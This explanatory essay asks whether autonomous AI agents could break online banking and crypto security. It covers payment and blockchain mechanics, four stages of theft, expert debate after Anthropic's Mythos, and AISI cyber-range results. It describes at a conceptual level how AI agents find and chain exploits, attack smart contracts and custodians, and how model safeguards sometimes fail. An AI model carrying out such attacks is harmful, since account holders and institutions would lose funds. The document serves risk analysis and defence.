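# Could autonomous AI defeat the security of online banking and crypto assets?

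## How banks and crypto custodians hold and move money

Money in a bank account and money in a crypto wallet are both entries in a computer record. A bank keeps its own record of what it owes each customer, and its staff and software control changes to it. Bitcoin and similar currencies instead use a network of computers that each keep a copy of the record and apply the same rules to every proposed change. Stealing from either system means getting a change made that the owner did not want.

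Human criminals have long known how to defeat the security of online banking and crypto assets. In 2026 bank supervisors began to worry that an AI system might do so without human direction, and perhaps better than the best criminals. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, links the renewed concern to Anthropic's announcement of its AI model Mythos that April. Mythos can find flaws in software, write programs that exploit them, and link several into a longer attack. Finding a software flaw isn't enough to steal money, though. An attacker must still get through many other systems to reach the money, and these differ between banks and blockchains.

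### One bank payment

Take a customer of Bank A who owes money to a builder, and suppose the builder has his account at Bank B.

First the customer logs in, and the bank has to establish that she is who she claims to be, which is called *authentication*. A password is something she knows, a phone or hardware token is something she has, and a fingerprint is something she is. Multi-factor authentication requires more than one kind of evidence. In the FFIEC's *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* (2021), US bank regulators judged a single factor inadequate for customers who make high-risk payments, even with other controls around it. They added that second factors vary in strength, since a criminal who gets between the customer and the bank can intercept a one-time code.

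*Authorisation* is the check, separate from authentication, that a logged-in person or program may carry out a particular action. The regulators' examples include caps on the value and daily number of payments, permitted hours, and restrictions on which devices can add a new payee. A business customer can also require a second employee to approve certain payments. A thief who gets past authentication with a customer's password and phone may still be able to send only a small sum.

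Bank A then checks its internal ledger to see whether she has the money. The ledger is part of the core banking system, the software that manages accounts and processes deposits and withdrawals. According to the Kansas City Fed's *Core Banking Systems and Options for Modernization*, banks have often tied payment processing into old core systems, which makes the combined system hard to change. An intruder who added a million to her balance would change only Bank A's books, and would still need Bank A to pay another bank before he could spend the money elsewhere.

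Before that happens, fraud-screening software compares the payment with her usual behaviour. A sudden burst of payments can raise an alert, as can a change in how she types or swipes, which some banks record as another identity check. The bank can then hold the payment while someone investigates.

If the payment passes, Bank A has to notify Bank B. *How payments work*, from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, describes the usual route. Bank A sends the details to a clearing organisation, which gathers payments from many banks and sends instructions to a settlement system. A confirmation goes back through the clearing organisation to Bank B, which credits the builder, often a day after the customer submitted the payment. Across borders, banks commonly use Swift, a cooperative that connects more than 12,500 institutions and carries some 53 million messages a day. Swift's *Who we are* explains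 that Swift carries only the payment instructions and the banks transfer the money. The ability to send instructions in a bank's name is therefore valuable to an attacker.

Settlement is how the banks pay each other. Both have accounts at the central bank, and the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) describes three changes: Bank A lowers the payer's balance, central bank money moves from Bank A's account to Bank B's, and Bank B raises the payee's balance. Some systems settle each payment separately as it arrives. Others add up what the banks owe each other and settle one net amount per bank at fixed times, usually after customers have seen their balances change.

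Britain's high-value payment system, CHAPS, settles payments one at a time. In 2024 it handled about 208,000 a day, averaging £1.7 million each, according to the Bank of England's *A brief introduction to the Real-Time Gross Settlement system and CHAPS*. Those were about 0.5% of UK payments by number and 92% by value. CHAPS payments are irrevocable. After the point called *settlement finality*, nobody can reverse a payment under its system's rules, though a bank can still ask the receiving bank to send the money back.

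Instant payments complete the whole sequence in seconds. *FedNow Service*, a Federal Reserve product sheet from before the American system's launch, describes the steps. The payer's bank screens the payment and submits it to FedNow, which checks the format and sends the receiving bank a request to accept it. FedNow moves money between the two banks' accounts only after the receiving bank accepts, and the transfer is then final. The Federal Reserve planned a limit of $500,000 per payment at launch, with a default of $100,000. The limit has since risen to $10 million, though each bank can set a lower one, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow Service will raise transaction limit to $10 million*. At banks that don't, a fraud check has a few seconds to stop a payment of up to $10 million.

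### One blockchain payment

A blockchain is a ledger that a community of users shares, and under normal operation nobody can change a transaction once the network has published it. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), from the US standards institute NIST, gives roughly this definition.

Suppose the same customer pays the builder in cryptocurrency. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains that a crypto wallet stores its owner's *private key* rather than coins. This key is the secret number that signs her transactions, and whoever can use it controls the assets. A matching public key, which she can show to anyone, lets others check her signatures but not produce them.

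The wallet software writes a short message with the amount and the builder's address, a string of characters that serves as an account number. It then computes a signature from the message and the private key, and the signature fits only that message and that key. The wallet broadcasts the signed transaction to the network's computers, called nodes. Each node checks the signature and whether the sending address holds enough to pay.

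Nodes gather valid transactions into blocks, and the network has to agree on which block comes next. Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which computers compete to add the next block by performing computations. Ethereum, the largest network for blockchain programs, uses proof of stake, in which participants pledge coins that they can lose if they cheat. Every block includes a digital fingerprint of the block before it, so changing an old transaction would break the chain from that point on. When a block containing a payment joins the chain, the payment has its first *confirmation*. Each later block adds another, and a careful recipient waits for several.

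No step in this sequence checks the owner's identity. Her signature provides both authentication and authorisation, so a thief who has copied her private key can produce equally valid signatures. She can't reset the key as she could a password. SEC staff note that nobody can change or replace a private key once it has been created. If the key leaks, her only remedy is to move the assets to a new wallet before the thief takes them.

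*The Dark Art of Financial Disguise in Web3* (2025) explains that most people back up a wallet as a phrase of 12 or 24 words from a standard list of 2,048. Even 12 words allow about 5 × 10³⁹ sequences, far too many to find the key by guessing, so thieves look for a written copy of the phrase.

### Custodians, wallets and blockchain programs

Many crypto owners never handle a private key. They use a *custodian*, a firm such as an exchange that holds assets or keys for its customers, and log in with a password as they would at a bank. The custodian keeps an internal ledger of who owns what. A thief who gains access to its keys can take many customers' assets at once.

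A *hot wallet* stores keys on a system connected to the internet, which lets a custodian pay out withdrawals quickly. A *cold wallet* keeps keys offline, on a separate device or on paper. But NIST (2026), in notes for a workshop on blockchain security, warned that advanced attackers can get around cold-wallet controls by compromising surrounding systems or manipulating the people who prepare transactions.

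*Multi-party signing* means that several people or machines must take part in signing a transaction. In one version, which *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) treats as the simplest baseline, a program on the blockchain holds a list of, say, five public keys and releases funds only when it counts three valid signatures. In another, several machines hold shares of one key and jointly produce one ordinary signature. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) stresses that the complete key never exists in one place, even during signing. Both versions stop a thief who steals one key or one share, but they don't help if a tampered screen misdescribes a transaction and the required number of honest signers approve it.

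A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets according to rules written in its code. It runs when someone sends it a transaction, and the blockchain's nodes all carry out the same steps. On a public blockchain, anyone can inspect the code, so attackers can study it for as long as they like before attacking.

*DeFi* (decentralised finance) is trading, lending and borrowing run by smart contracts. A borrower deposits one asset into a contract as collateral, and the contract lends them another without a person approving the loan. Contracts often call one another, so an error in one can cause losses in others.

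A *bridge* is a service that locks assets on one blockchain and issues matching assets on another. The locked assets accumulate in one place, and an attacker who tricks the bridge into releasing them leaves the matching assets unbacked.

A *stablecoin* is a token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The most common kind is issued by a company that holds reserves and promises to redeem the tokens. These companies can often freeze tokens at a particular address, which gives them a power to intervene similar to a bank's.

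### The four stages of a theft

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An *exploit* is a program or sequence of actions that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect, such as moving funds. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so no fix exists yet. Aldasoro and colleagues note that criminals trade zero-days on a black market. None of these is itself money, and to get money a thief has to get through four stages, each with its own barrier.

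| Stage | Barrier at a bank | Barrier in crypto |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Customer and staff logins; separation between internal networks | The same at a custodian; for a private wallet, the device or paper that holds the key; for a public smart contract, almost nothing |
| Gaining the power to move funds | Authorisation: limits, extra checks, a second approver | The private key, or enough keys or shares to sign; for a smart contract, the correctness of its code |
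| Moving the funds | Fraud screening, the receiving bank's acceptance, settlement | A custodian's withdrawal checks, if it has any; after that, only the network's test that the transaction is valid |
| Keeping the funds | Accounts in verified names, requests for return, courts | A public trail, freezes by exchanges and stablecoin issuers, the need to turn tokens into spendable money |

Stealing money from a bank account involves more institutions than stealing crypto. A thief who has got past Bank A's login and payment limits still needs Bank B to accept the transfer and an account there to receive it. US law requires banks to verify a customer's identity before opening an account, so the thief must deceive a second bank or recruit someone who already has an account. Crypto transfers require none of these steps. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversibility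 and the freedom to open accounts and transfer funds without identification among crypto's characteristic features. Software can create its own wallet in a moment, without identity documents or a human accomplice.

The stages can also run together. Someone who finds a vulnerability in a public smart contract may need no login or stolen key, because one transaction can trigger the flaw and take the assets, completing the first three stages at once. NIST gives the example of a small coding mistake in a contract's access rules that permits unauthorised transfers. At a custodian the stages usually stay separate, and getting in may not involve a software flaw. According to NIST, North Korean operatives have taken IT jobs at cryptocurrency firms and used the access that came with the job. They still had to reach the keys or the people who sign transactions.

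For this reason, a report that an AI model has "hacked a bank" or "broken a wallet" is hard to interpret without knowing which stage the model completed. Taking control of an office computer at a bank is a serious breach, but the attacker may still be far from able to make a payment. An attacker who controls a hot wallet's key has almost completed the theft.

### What counts as autonomous, and as better than the best humans

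An *autonomous system* here means an AI agent that uses tools to plan and carry out a many-step task without a person directing the steps. A person may still have chosen the target and started the program. By contrast, a human attacker might ask a model to explain some code or draft a deceptive email, then decide what to do next himself. That can also be dangerous, but his time and judgement limit how far it goes. Aldasoro and colleagues see the turning point as a model that can reliably link the steps of an attack and adapt them to its target with limited human oversight, which is harder than finding one flaw. Researchers test for this ability in a *cyber range*, a simulated network where they measure an attacker's progress through a long intrusion. The UK's AI Security Institute uses one that has 32 steps and ends with control of a whole corporate network.

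Aldasoro and colleagues write that the newest models increase the "speed, scale and complexity" of attacks. These correspond fairly closely to the three things that "exceeding the best human attackers" can mean.

One sense is greater skill on a single hard target. An AI system would meet this standard if it found a way into a well-defended custodian that an elite human team would have missed, with both given as much time as they wanted. This is the most demanding sense, and the one people usually have in mind when they imagine an AI emptying a major bank.

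Even if an AI system finds no flaws that a good specialist couldn't find, it might find them in an hour instead of a month. Speed matters most when attackers and defenders are in a race. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can learn from it where the flaw was, and every institution is exposed until it installs the fix. After a theft, the thief races to move the assets before the firms that could freeze them do so.

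The last sense is attacking more targets at once. This doesn't require an exceptionally skilled AI system, because copies of it can work in parallel for as long as someone pays for the computing. Aldasoro and colleagues put the cost of a full attack at roughly $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos, about a fifth of that with other leading models, and $50 to $100 with the cheapest. If a $100 attempt worked one time in a thousand, each success would cost $100,000 on average. Attacks on ordinary household accounts would lose money at that rate, but attacks on exchanges with millions in their hot wallets would be very profitable. However, the low figures are the price of running a cheaper model on the same volume of text, and a cheaper model may fail at targets that Mythos can break.

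## Four positions on how far AI will get

Since Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the people who run, regulate and defend financial systems have taken roughly four positions on how far AI attackers will get. Central bankers and staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) mostly expect attackers to gain on defenders across all of finance. Some security specialists think crypto will fail first. Some crypto investors and founders think the alarm is out of proportion to the losses so far. Anthropic and others expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, if they can get through a dangerous period first. These positions can overlap, since crypto could fail first and defenders could still win later.

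### Attackers gain the upper hand across finance

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. A week after the Mythos announcement, he said that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world" open (Reuters, *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, 2026). His tone has since become more measured, but he's no less worried. In July he explained his reasoning to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (Bailey, 2026). In August the FSB (2026) announced his letter to the G20's finance ministers and described cyber risk as the "most immediate concern" from frontier AI, the most capable models of the day.

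The argument starts from the claim that hacking suits AI unusually well. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that an attack follows a fairly standard sequence of steps, each producing output a model can read, such as an error message or a system log. The model also learns at once whether a step worked, and AI systems improve fastest on tasks with such quick, clear feedback.

The next premise is that a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that cheaper tools can shift the balance towards attackers even if both sides adopt them at the same pace. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 systems, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can find and use. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is about 63%. If AI helped the bank halve the risk on every system, the chance would still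 be about 39%.

This arithmetic only covers getting in, though. To steal money from a bank, a thief then has to beat every remaining barrier. With five independent barriers and an even chance at each, he would succeed about 3% of the time. Trying again would improve his odds, but each failed attempt risks alerting the bank. So the "one way in" argument is much stronger for break-ins than for completed thefts.

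The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) argues that attackers also have a time advantage, because they can find and exploit a flaw faster than an institution can repair it. Bailey warns that large numbers of newly discovered flaws could cause outages even if no criminal ever used them, because banks and their suppliers would have to change their software faster and more often, and some of those changes would go wrong.

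Banks also use many of the same operating systems, cloud services and payment networks, so one flaw can expose many of them on the same day. In the IMF staff note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) consider this a bigger danger than any new kind of attack. As a warning, they cite purely technical faults in the Bank of England's settlement system in 2023 and the eurozone's payment services in February 2025, both of which spilled over into core financial markets. They add that AI can find flaws in old or specialised code written in programming languages that few human attackers know. Many banks run core systems on such code, and its obscurity has given them some protection.

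Bailey agrees with the sceptics that success in a simulated network doesn't show that a model could reliably attack a well-defended real target. He writes that other evidence suggests even the best models struggle to work reliably, persistently and covertly in realistic conditions. They can also be expensive to run at scale, and in July only trusted partners had access to the most powerful versions. The IMF adds that closed, industry-specific financial software is harder to attack than open-source software, which anyone can read.

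They answer that none of these limits will last. Bailey notes that models have already overcome constraints that experts thought were serious, and that the safeguards meant to block harmful use don't always work. He also expects similar abilities to reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run with far weaker safeguards. The IMF expects the existing protections to "erode quickly" as capabilities spread and models leak. The whole position depends on this forecast, because banks would have plenty of time to repair their software if the limits lasted ten years.

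None of these officials predicts that an AI system will empty the accounts of a major bank. The IMF fears interrupted payments, a loss of confidence, and institutions forced to sell assets quickly at low prices. An attacker who only wants to shut down the payment system doesn't need to move money through another bank or hide it afterwards, so the fraud screening and account checks that make theft hard would do little to stop them.

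Banks have sounded calmer. In late April, a group convened by the Bank of England concluded that British finance was "prepared" for the new models, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). But many institutions couldn't yet judge. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* quotes an executive at a large bank in Europe that hadn't been able to test Mythos. He said the threat was obviously serious if Anthropic's claims were true, "but it is too early to know".

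### Crypto fails first because it removed the human checks

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security, has long disliked smart contracts because, as he writes in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (Schneier 2025), "a human process is actually a security feature." He doesn't develop the point there, but the bank payment described earlier illustrates it. A second employee can refuse to approve a transfer, a fraud investigator can hold it, and a court can order the money returned. Each of them can decide that something is wrong with an instruction even if it is formally valid. A smart contract carries out any transaction that satisfies its code, without a person to make that judgment.

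Schneier was commenting on research by Anthropic, which had chosen smart contracts for testing AI attackers partly because their code is public and runs without human involvement, so a flaw can lead directly to theft. Anthropic gives the example of Balancer, a program for trading cryptocurrencies. In November 2025 an attacker found that it rounded some amounts in the wrong direction, and used the error to withdraw more than $120 million of other people's money. At a bank, a rounding error in the software would not normally be enough on its own to let someone withdraw that much.

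Manuel Aráoz, who co-founded OpenZeppelin, a company that checks smart contracts for flaws, holds the starkest version of this view. The Block's *OpenZeppelin founder says he now considers 'all of DeFi' unsafe* (2026) reported his announcement in May 2026 that he no longer considered any of DeFi safe, including long-established lending services such as Aave and Compound. He said he'd been telling friends and family to take their money out. He thinks AI coding agents are already "superhuman at finding vulnerabilities", and that smart contract security is too lopsided because defenders have to fix every bug while a thief needs only one.

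Aldasoro and colleagues make the same point about banks, but it applies more strongly to DeFi, where one flaw can be enough for an attacker to take the deposits. An attacker is much more likely to get past one barrier than five in a row.

There's also an economic argument that AI makes smaller targets worth attacking. Until recently, finding a flaw took a skilled person weeks, and few people had the skill. Aneirin Flynn, who runs the security firm Failsafe, says in Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink* that AI has cut the search from months to days or even hours. A contract holding $20,000 isn't worth a month of an expert's time, but it's well worth a $100 search. zkSecurity, a firm that audits cryptographic software, says small services that nobody used to bother with become ideal targets. It adds that services using the most advanced cryptography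 had an "accidental shelter" because most attackers couldn't understand their code. AI removes that protection, much as it does for old banking code.

Aráoz's reasons don't fully support his conclusion. Even if AI agents are superhuman at finding flaws in general, a particular contract may have no serious ones left. A short, simple program that experts have attacked for years is less likely to have them than a complicated new one. The pseudonymous developer Banteg made roughly this argument in CryptoSlate's *Have AI agents made the entire $148 billion DeFi sector unsafe?*, accepting that attackers have the advantage but advising people to choose older, well-tested services rather than leave DeFi altogether. OpenZeppelin, where Aráoz hasn't worked for years, also distanced itself from him. It called the threat real but manageable, according to The Defiant's *OpenZeppelin Pushes Back After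 Ex-CTO Declares All of DeFi Unsafe*.

Age may protect code less than Banteg hopes, though. The security firm CertiK counted 73 thefts in the first half of 2026 that exploited flaws in code at least a year old, compared with 45 in all of 2025. In Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026), CertiK investigator Natalie Newson treats the rise as a sign that attackers are now using AI to search far more code, but admits that it's hard to prove AI's part in any single theft.

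The safeguards that DeFi services are adding give Schneier's position some support. CryptoSlate reports that they include transaction monitoring, emergency pauses and requirements for several people to sign, and notes that these bring human discretion back into systems designed to avoid it. But a theft that takes one transaction is over before anyone can read an alert, so a human check needs a delay or a withdrawal limit to work. Otherwise software has to decide whether to pause.

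Schneier and Aráoz are talking about smart contracts, and their argument doesn't apply to all of crypto. An exchange that keeps its customers' coins in cold wallets still has employees who approve large transfers, which is the human process that Schneier values. But a thief may be able to fool those employees.

### The danger is overstated

In April 2026 Haseeb Qureshi, a managing partner at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, called Mythos "COVID for software" and "actually apocalyptic in the wrong hands", in remarks quoted in Hypernative's *From EVMbench to Mythos* (2026). By July he was calling fears of a DeFi "hackpocalypse" a "false alarm". The April remarks were about what might happen if criminals got hold of Mythos, and the July one was about what had happened so far, so they don't quite contradict each other.

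Qureshi gave two reasons for his change of tone, both reported by Cointelegraph. Thieves were taking less money per month in 2026 than before, even counting two very large thefts in April, and the median theft was getting smaller. He reasoned that losses should be rising if AI had given criminals a major new power.

Lower monthly losses do count against the predictions of immediate collapse. The falling median is harder to interpret. If AI makes small contracts worth attacking, there should be many more small thefts, which would lower the median. So a smaller median theft could mean either that AI is having little effect or that it is having the effect zkSecurity describes. We would also need to know whether the number of thefts was rising to tell which. The total stolen is hard to interpret too, because it depends on how much money is in DeFi and on the price of crypto, and a couple of huge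 thefts can make up most of a year's total.

Other sceptics look at how thieves got in. According to CryptoSlate, OpenZeppelin argued that most large recent losses came from stolen keys, deceived employees, poor access controls and forged bridge messages, rather than from flaws in contracts that specialists had checked. Stani Kulechov, who founded Aave, said that much of the remaining weakness lies in how companies run day to day. He also said DeFi had become safer, partly through limits on how much a service can lend against each asset and through formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program follows a stated rule. Hayden Adams, who founded the trading service Uniswap, thinks well-built contracts can be very secure and expects AI mainly to expose badly written ones sooner.

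If they're right, attacks that exploit flaws in contract code cause only a minority of the losses, even if an AI system is brilliant at reading that code. An attacker who wants an exchange's keys may do better to spend months befriending one of its engineers. That takes patience, a believable identity and some judgement about people, and it's less obvious that AI agents can do it without human direction.

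The sceptics can also point out that an AI that finds a flaw may not be able to exploit it. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested AI agents on 22 recent thefts. No agent carried out a complete attack, although the best one identified 65% of the flaws. This contradicted OpenAI and two crypto firms, which had concluded from an earlier test that finding flaws was the hard part. If Peng and colleagues are right, Aráoz could be correct that AI is superhuman at finding bugs but wrong about the consequences.

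Peng and colleagues, who work at Zhejiang University and the security firm BlockSec, disputed the claim that AI would soon replace human auditors, the specialists who check contracts before release. They concluded that AI agents miss too much to work alone, which is bad news for anyone relying on AI for defence. They were not arguing that the danger is overstated. They also ran their tests in February and March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos.

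The security company Hypernative describes failed attacks on a real blockchain by would-be thieves who seem to have asked an AI model to write the attack programs. One of them accidentally published his program's source code. Hypernative, which sells protection against such attacks, expects the failures to be temporary.

One of three good replies to the sceptics is that AI can attack people as well as code. Stephen Ajayi, an engineer at the security firm Hacken, agrees that the "hackpocalypse" story is overstated if it means that AI has already replaced stolen keys and human error as the main cause of losses. But he says AI is already helping criminals choose which employees to target and write convincing messages to them, and he warns against confusing "not dominant yet" with "not coming". Ronghui Gu, who runs CertiK, accepts that attackers increasingly target a company's operations and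 suppliers instead of its smart contracts, but still thinks AI favours the attackers, according to The Block's *'It's an unfair game'*. The fact that most losses come from human error and stolen keys therefore shows where security is weakest, but not whether AI can get past it.

Another reply is that an unreliable attacker can still be dangerous if each attempt costs little. An AI agent that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 43% chance of succeeding at least once in eleven independent attempts. zkSecurity makes this argument without the numbers. The argument is strongest for public contracts, which attackers can rehearse against in private as often as they like, and weakest for banks, which may notice repeated attempts. It also assumes that the attempts are independent, but an agent that doesn't understand how to complete a particular attack may fail the same way every time.

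The last reply is that losses in the first half of 2026 reflect the tools criminals had then. There was no evidence that any of them had Mythos, so we can't learn much from a quiet few months about what would happen if they did.

### Defenders gain more once the transition is over

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it didn't release the model to the public. It gave access to about 40 companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems and start fixing them. The Irish Times quotes Anthropic's warning that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the consequences could be severe. The plan is based on the assumptions that dangerous models will become widely available whatever Anthropic does, and that defenders will be much safer if they've had a head start.

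OpenAI has done something similar, offering models with fewer restrictions on security work to a limited number of vetted organisations. According to the IMF, OpenAI assumes there will be more flaws and more attacks, and tries to equip defenders faster. *Cyber Risk is Going to Peak* (2026), by the investment firm Activant Capital, makes the bolder prediction that the danger will rise and then "the window will close".

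Defenders might gain more in the end, for several reasons. They own the source code and can test it before anyone else sees it, whereas an outsider attacking a bank usually has to work without it. The IMF notes that AI can help remove flaws while programmers are still writing the software, before any attacker can use them. Once a bank fixes a flaw, a criminal who discovers it later can't exploit it, however good his AI model is. Aldasoro and colleagues accept that the quick feedback that makes hacking easy for AI also makes attacks easier to anticipate and detect.

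An invented example shows how much a head start matters. Suppose a widely used program contains 1,000 hidden flaws and its developers add 100 new ones every year. Each year defenders find 8% of the flaws (80) and attackers find 2% (20), so the total stays at 1,000. Now suppose AI makes both sides ten times faster. At first attackers find flaws at a rate of 200 a year, ten times as many as before. But the old flaws run out quickly, and the number of hidden flaws settles at about 100. Attackers then find about 20 a year, as they did before AI.

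If attackers and defenders speed up equally, the risk rises for a period and then returns to normal. Defenders end up better off only if they speed up more than attackers do, or if developers write fewer flawed programs. Early access to AI tools helps with the dangerous period because defenders can fix many of the existing flaws before attackers get the same tools. But if early access lasts only a few months, it makes no long-term difference unless defenders also keep some permanent advantage, such as access to their own source code.

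Past improvements in software security are somewhat encouraging. According to an essay in Lawfare, Microsoft responded to pressure over the insecurity of Windows by taking 8,500 employees off new features and spending two months retraining staff to design secure software. Companies also began to use layered defences, so that one failure no longer gave an attacker access to everything. But as software became harder to break into, hackers relied more on deception. If AI helps defenders fix their code, thieves may put more effort into fooling the people who hold the keys, which is already how many of the largest crypto thefts happen.

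The example with 1,000 flaws also leaves out a serious problem, the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it. A bank has to test a repair before installing it, and may have to wait for a supplier to write one. Some smart contracts can't be changed once they're on the blockchain, so their owners have to persuade everyone to move their money to a new one. Until the flaw is fixed, its discovery can help attackers as much as defenders. Adrian and colleagues add that AI defences need good data, well-integrated systems and sound governance, which some firms and countries lack. They also say that access to the best defensive tools may remain concentrated in a few institutions and places.

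A private company also decides who gets the head start, which is uncomfortable. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic as a responsible company, but told Bloomberg TV that she didn't think there was any governance framework for handling the problem. Several European regulators complained that they couldn't judge the threat because they hadn't been able to test the model.

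### Where they disagree

The disagreement about AI's skill is partly about which skills matter. Aráoz is impressed by how well AI finds flaws. Peng and colleagues found that agents got stuck later, when turning a known flaw into a profitable attack. Bailey doubts whether models can yet stay hidden inside a defended network. An AI system could find flaws better than any human and still be worse than a competent criminal at the other two tasks. A test could show that AI exceeds the best human attackers only if it covered the whole attack, on a target that wasn't in the model's training data, with defenders trying to stop the attack.

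The threat depends partly on how strong the barriers unrelated to software flaws are. Finding bugs doesn't let an attacker guess a private key or make a second employee approve a payment. If encryption and human approval hold up well against AI, even a superhuman bug-finder would be limited mostly to smart contracts and careless companies. But the sceptics' best evidence shows that deception and stolen keys already cause most of the large losses, which would count against their position if AI turns out to be very good at deceiving people.

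Whether crypto is more exposed than banking depends on how long the differences between them last. The human checks Schneier describes are disappearing from some bank payments too, because instant systems such as FedNow leave almost no time for them. Meanwhile, DeFi services are becoming more like banks by adding pauses and approvals. The IMF says banks are also protected because outsiders can't easily read their software, but it expects that protection to weaken. However good AI gets at reading code, a thief who breaks into a bank still has to send the money somewhere.

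The largest disagreement is over whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same technology. Aldasoro and colleagues expect the difference in costs to favour attackers even when both sides have equal access, while Anthropic is betting that defenders can use a head start to remove the flaws first. Bailey thinks the answer depends on how quickly and thoroughly firms fix their systems, whether future models improve more at attack or at defence, and how soon criminals get access to those models. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was uncertain and used three scenarios instead of one forecast. In all three, AI may leave firms with many more flaws to fix.

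## How AI agents compare with expert attackers on computer networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, has measured their hacking ability since 2023. Aldasoro and colleagues take most of their evidence about attackers' new abilities from AISI's results. AISI runs its tests on simulated company networks rather than banks, but much of a bank's network resembles any other large company's, with office computers, file servers and a central system that controls which employees can log in to what. An AI agent that could take over such a network by itself could complete the first stage of a bank theft, which is getting in.

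### Short tasks

AISI's older test has 95 short tasks. In each one, AISI plants a flaw in a system and hides a piece of text behind it, and the model has to find the flaw and use it to retrieve the text. Human hackers compete in the same format, called "capture the flag". The tasks have four levels of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. An expert task can require up to ten years' experience, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), from Britain's technology ministry, DSIT.

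No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic gave to selected companies, had a pass rate of 68.6% on these tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 71.4%. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI's first report on the model, gives Mythos a pass rate of 73%. AISI ran each model about five times per task, so gaps of two or three percentage points don't show which model is better.

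When AI agents competed directly against people in 2025, they beat most of them but not the top teams. Palisade Research, which studies what AI agents can do, entered four in a contest with nearly 18,000 human players. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that the best agent solved 20 of the 62 tasks and came 859th, ahead of about 90% of the human teams. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports that the training company Hack The Box found a similar pattern in a contest with 403 human teams. The AI teams kept up on simple, one-step problems, but people did far better on challenges with many steps.

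Models have improved a great deal since then. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of task, in expert working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes. AISI calculated in February 2026 that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, models would have needed nearly two years to get from 16 minutes to eight hours. But within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview was completing, on every attempt, all six of the AISI tasks estimated to take an expert eight hours or more.

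Six tasks is a small sample. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and it timed only a few people on the longest tasks, so the true human times could be quite different. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write), which it says makes the models look weaker than they are.

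### The 32-step intrusion

Short tasks mostly test one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder has to combine many skills and recover from mistakes. AISI therefore built a 32-step cyber range called The Last Ones. The attacker starts with access to the network and explores it. Later milestones include stealing login details from a browser, breaking into a web application to gain higher privileges, and finally taking control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the range.

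Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had failed every time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some people who saw little difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5 were looking at results from the earlier, weaker version.

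Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase a model's chance of completing a long attack. If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would complete all 32 steps in about 30% of attempts. Raising that to 98.4% per step would double the completion rate to 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can retry, so this is only a rough guide, but it explains how a model can go from usually failing to usually succeeding without becoming much better at any particular task.

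The network in The Last Ones had nobody defending it. AISI says it also lacked defensive software that real companies often have, and that the models were not penalized for setting off security alerts. At a bank, one such alert could lead staff to disconnect the computer the intruder was using. The network also had no core banking system, payment software or second employee to approve a transfer. AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access.

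### A hardened network

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

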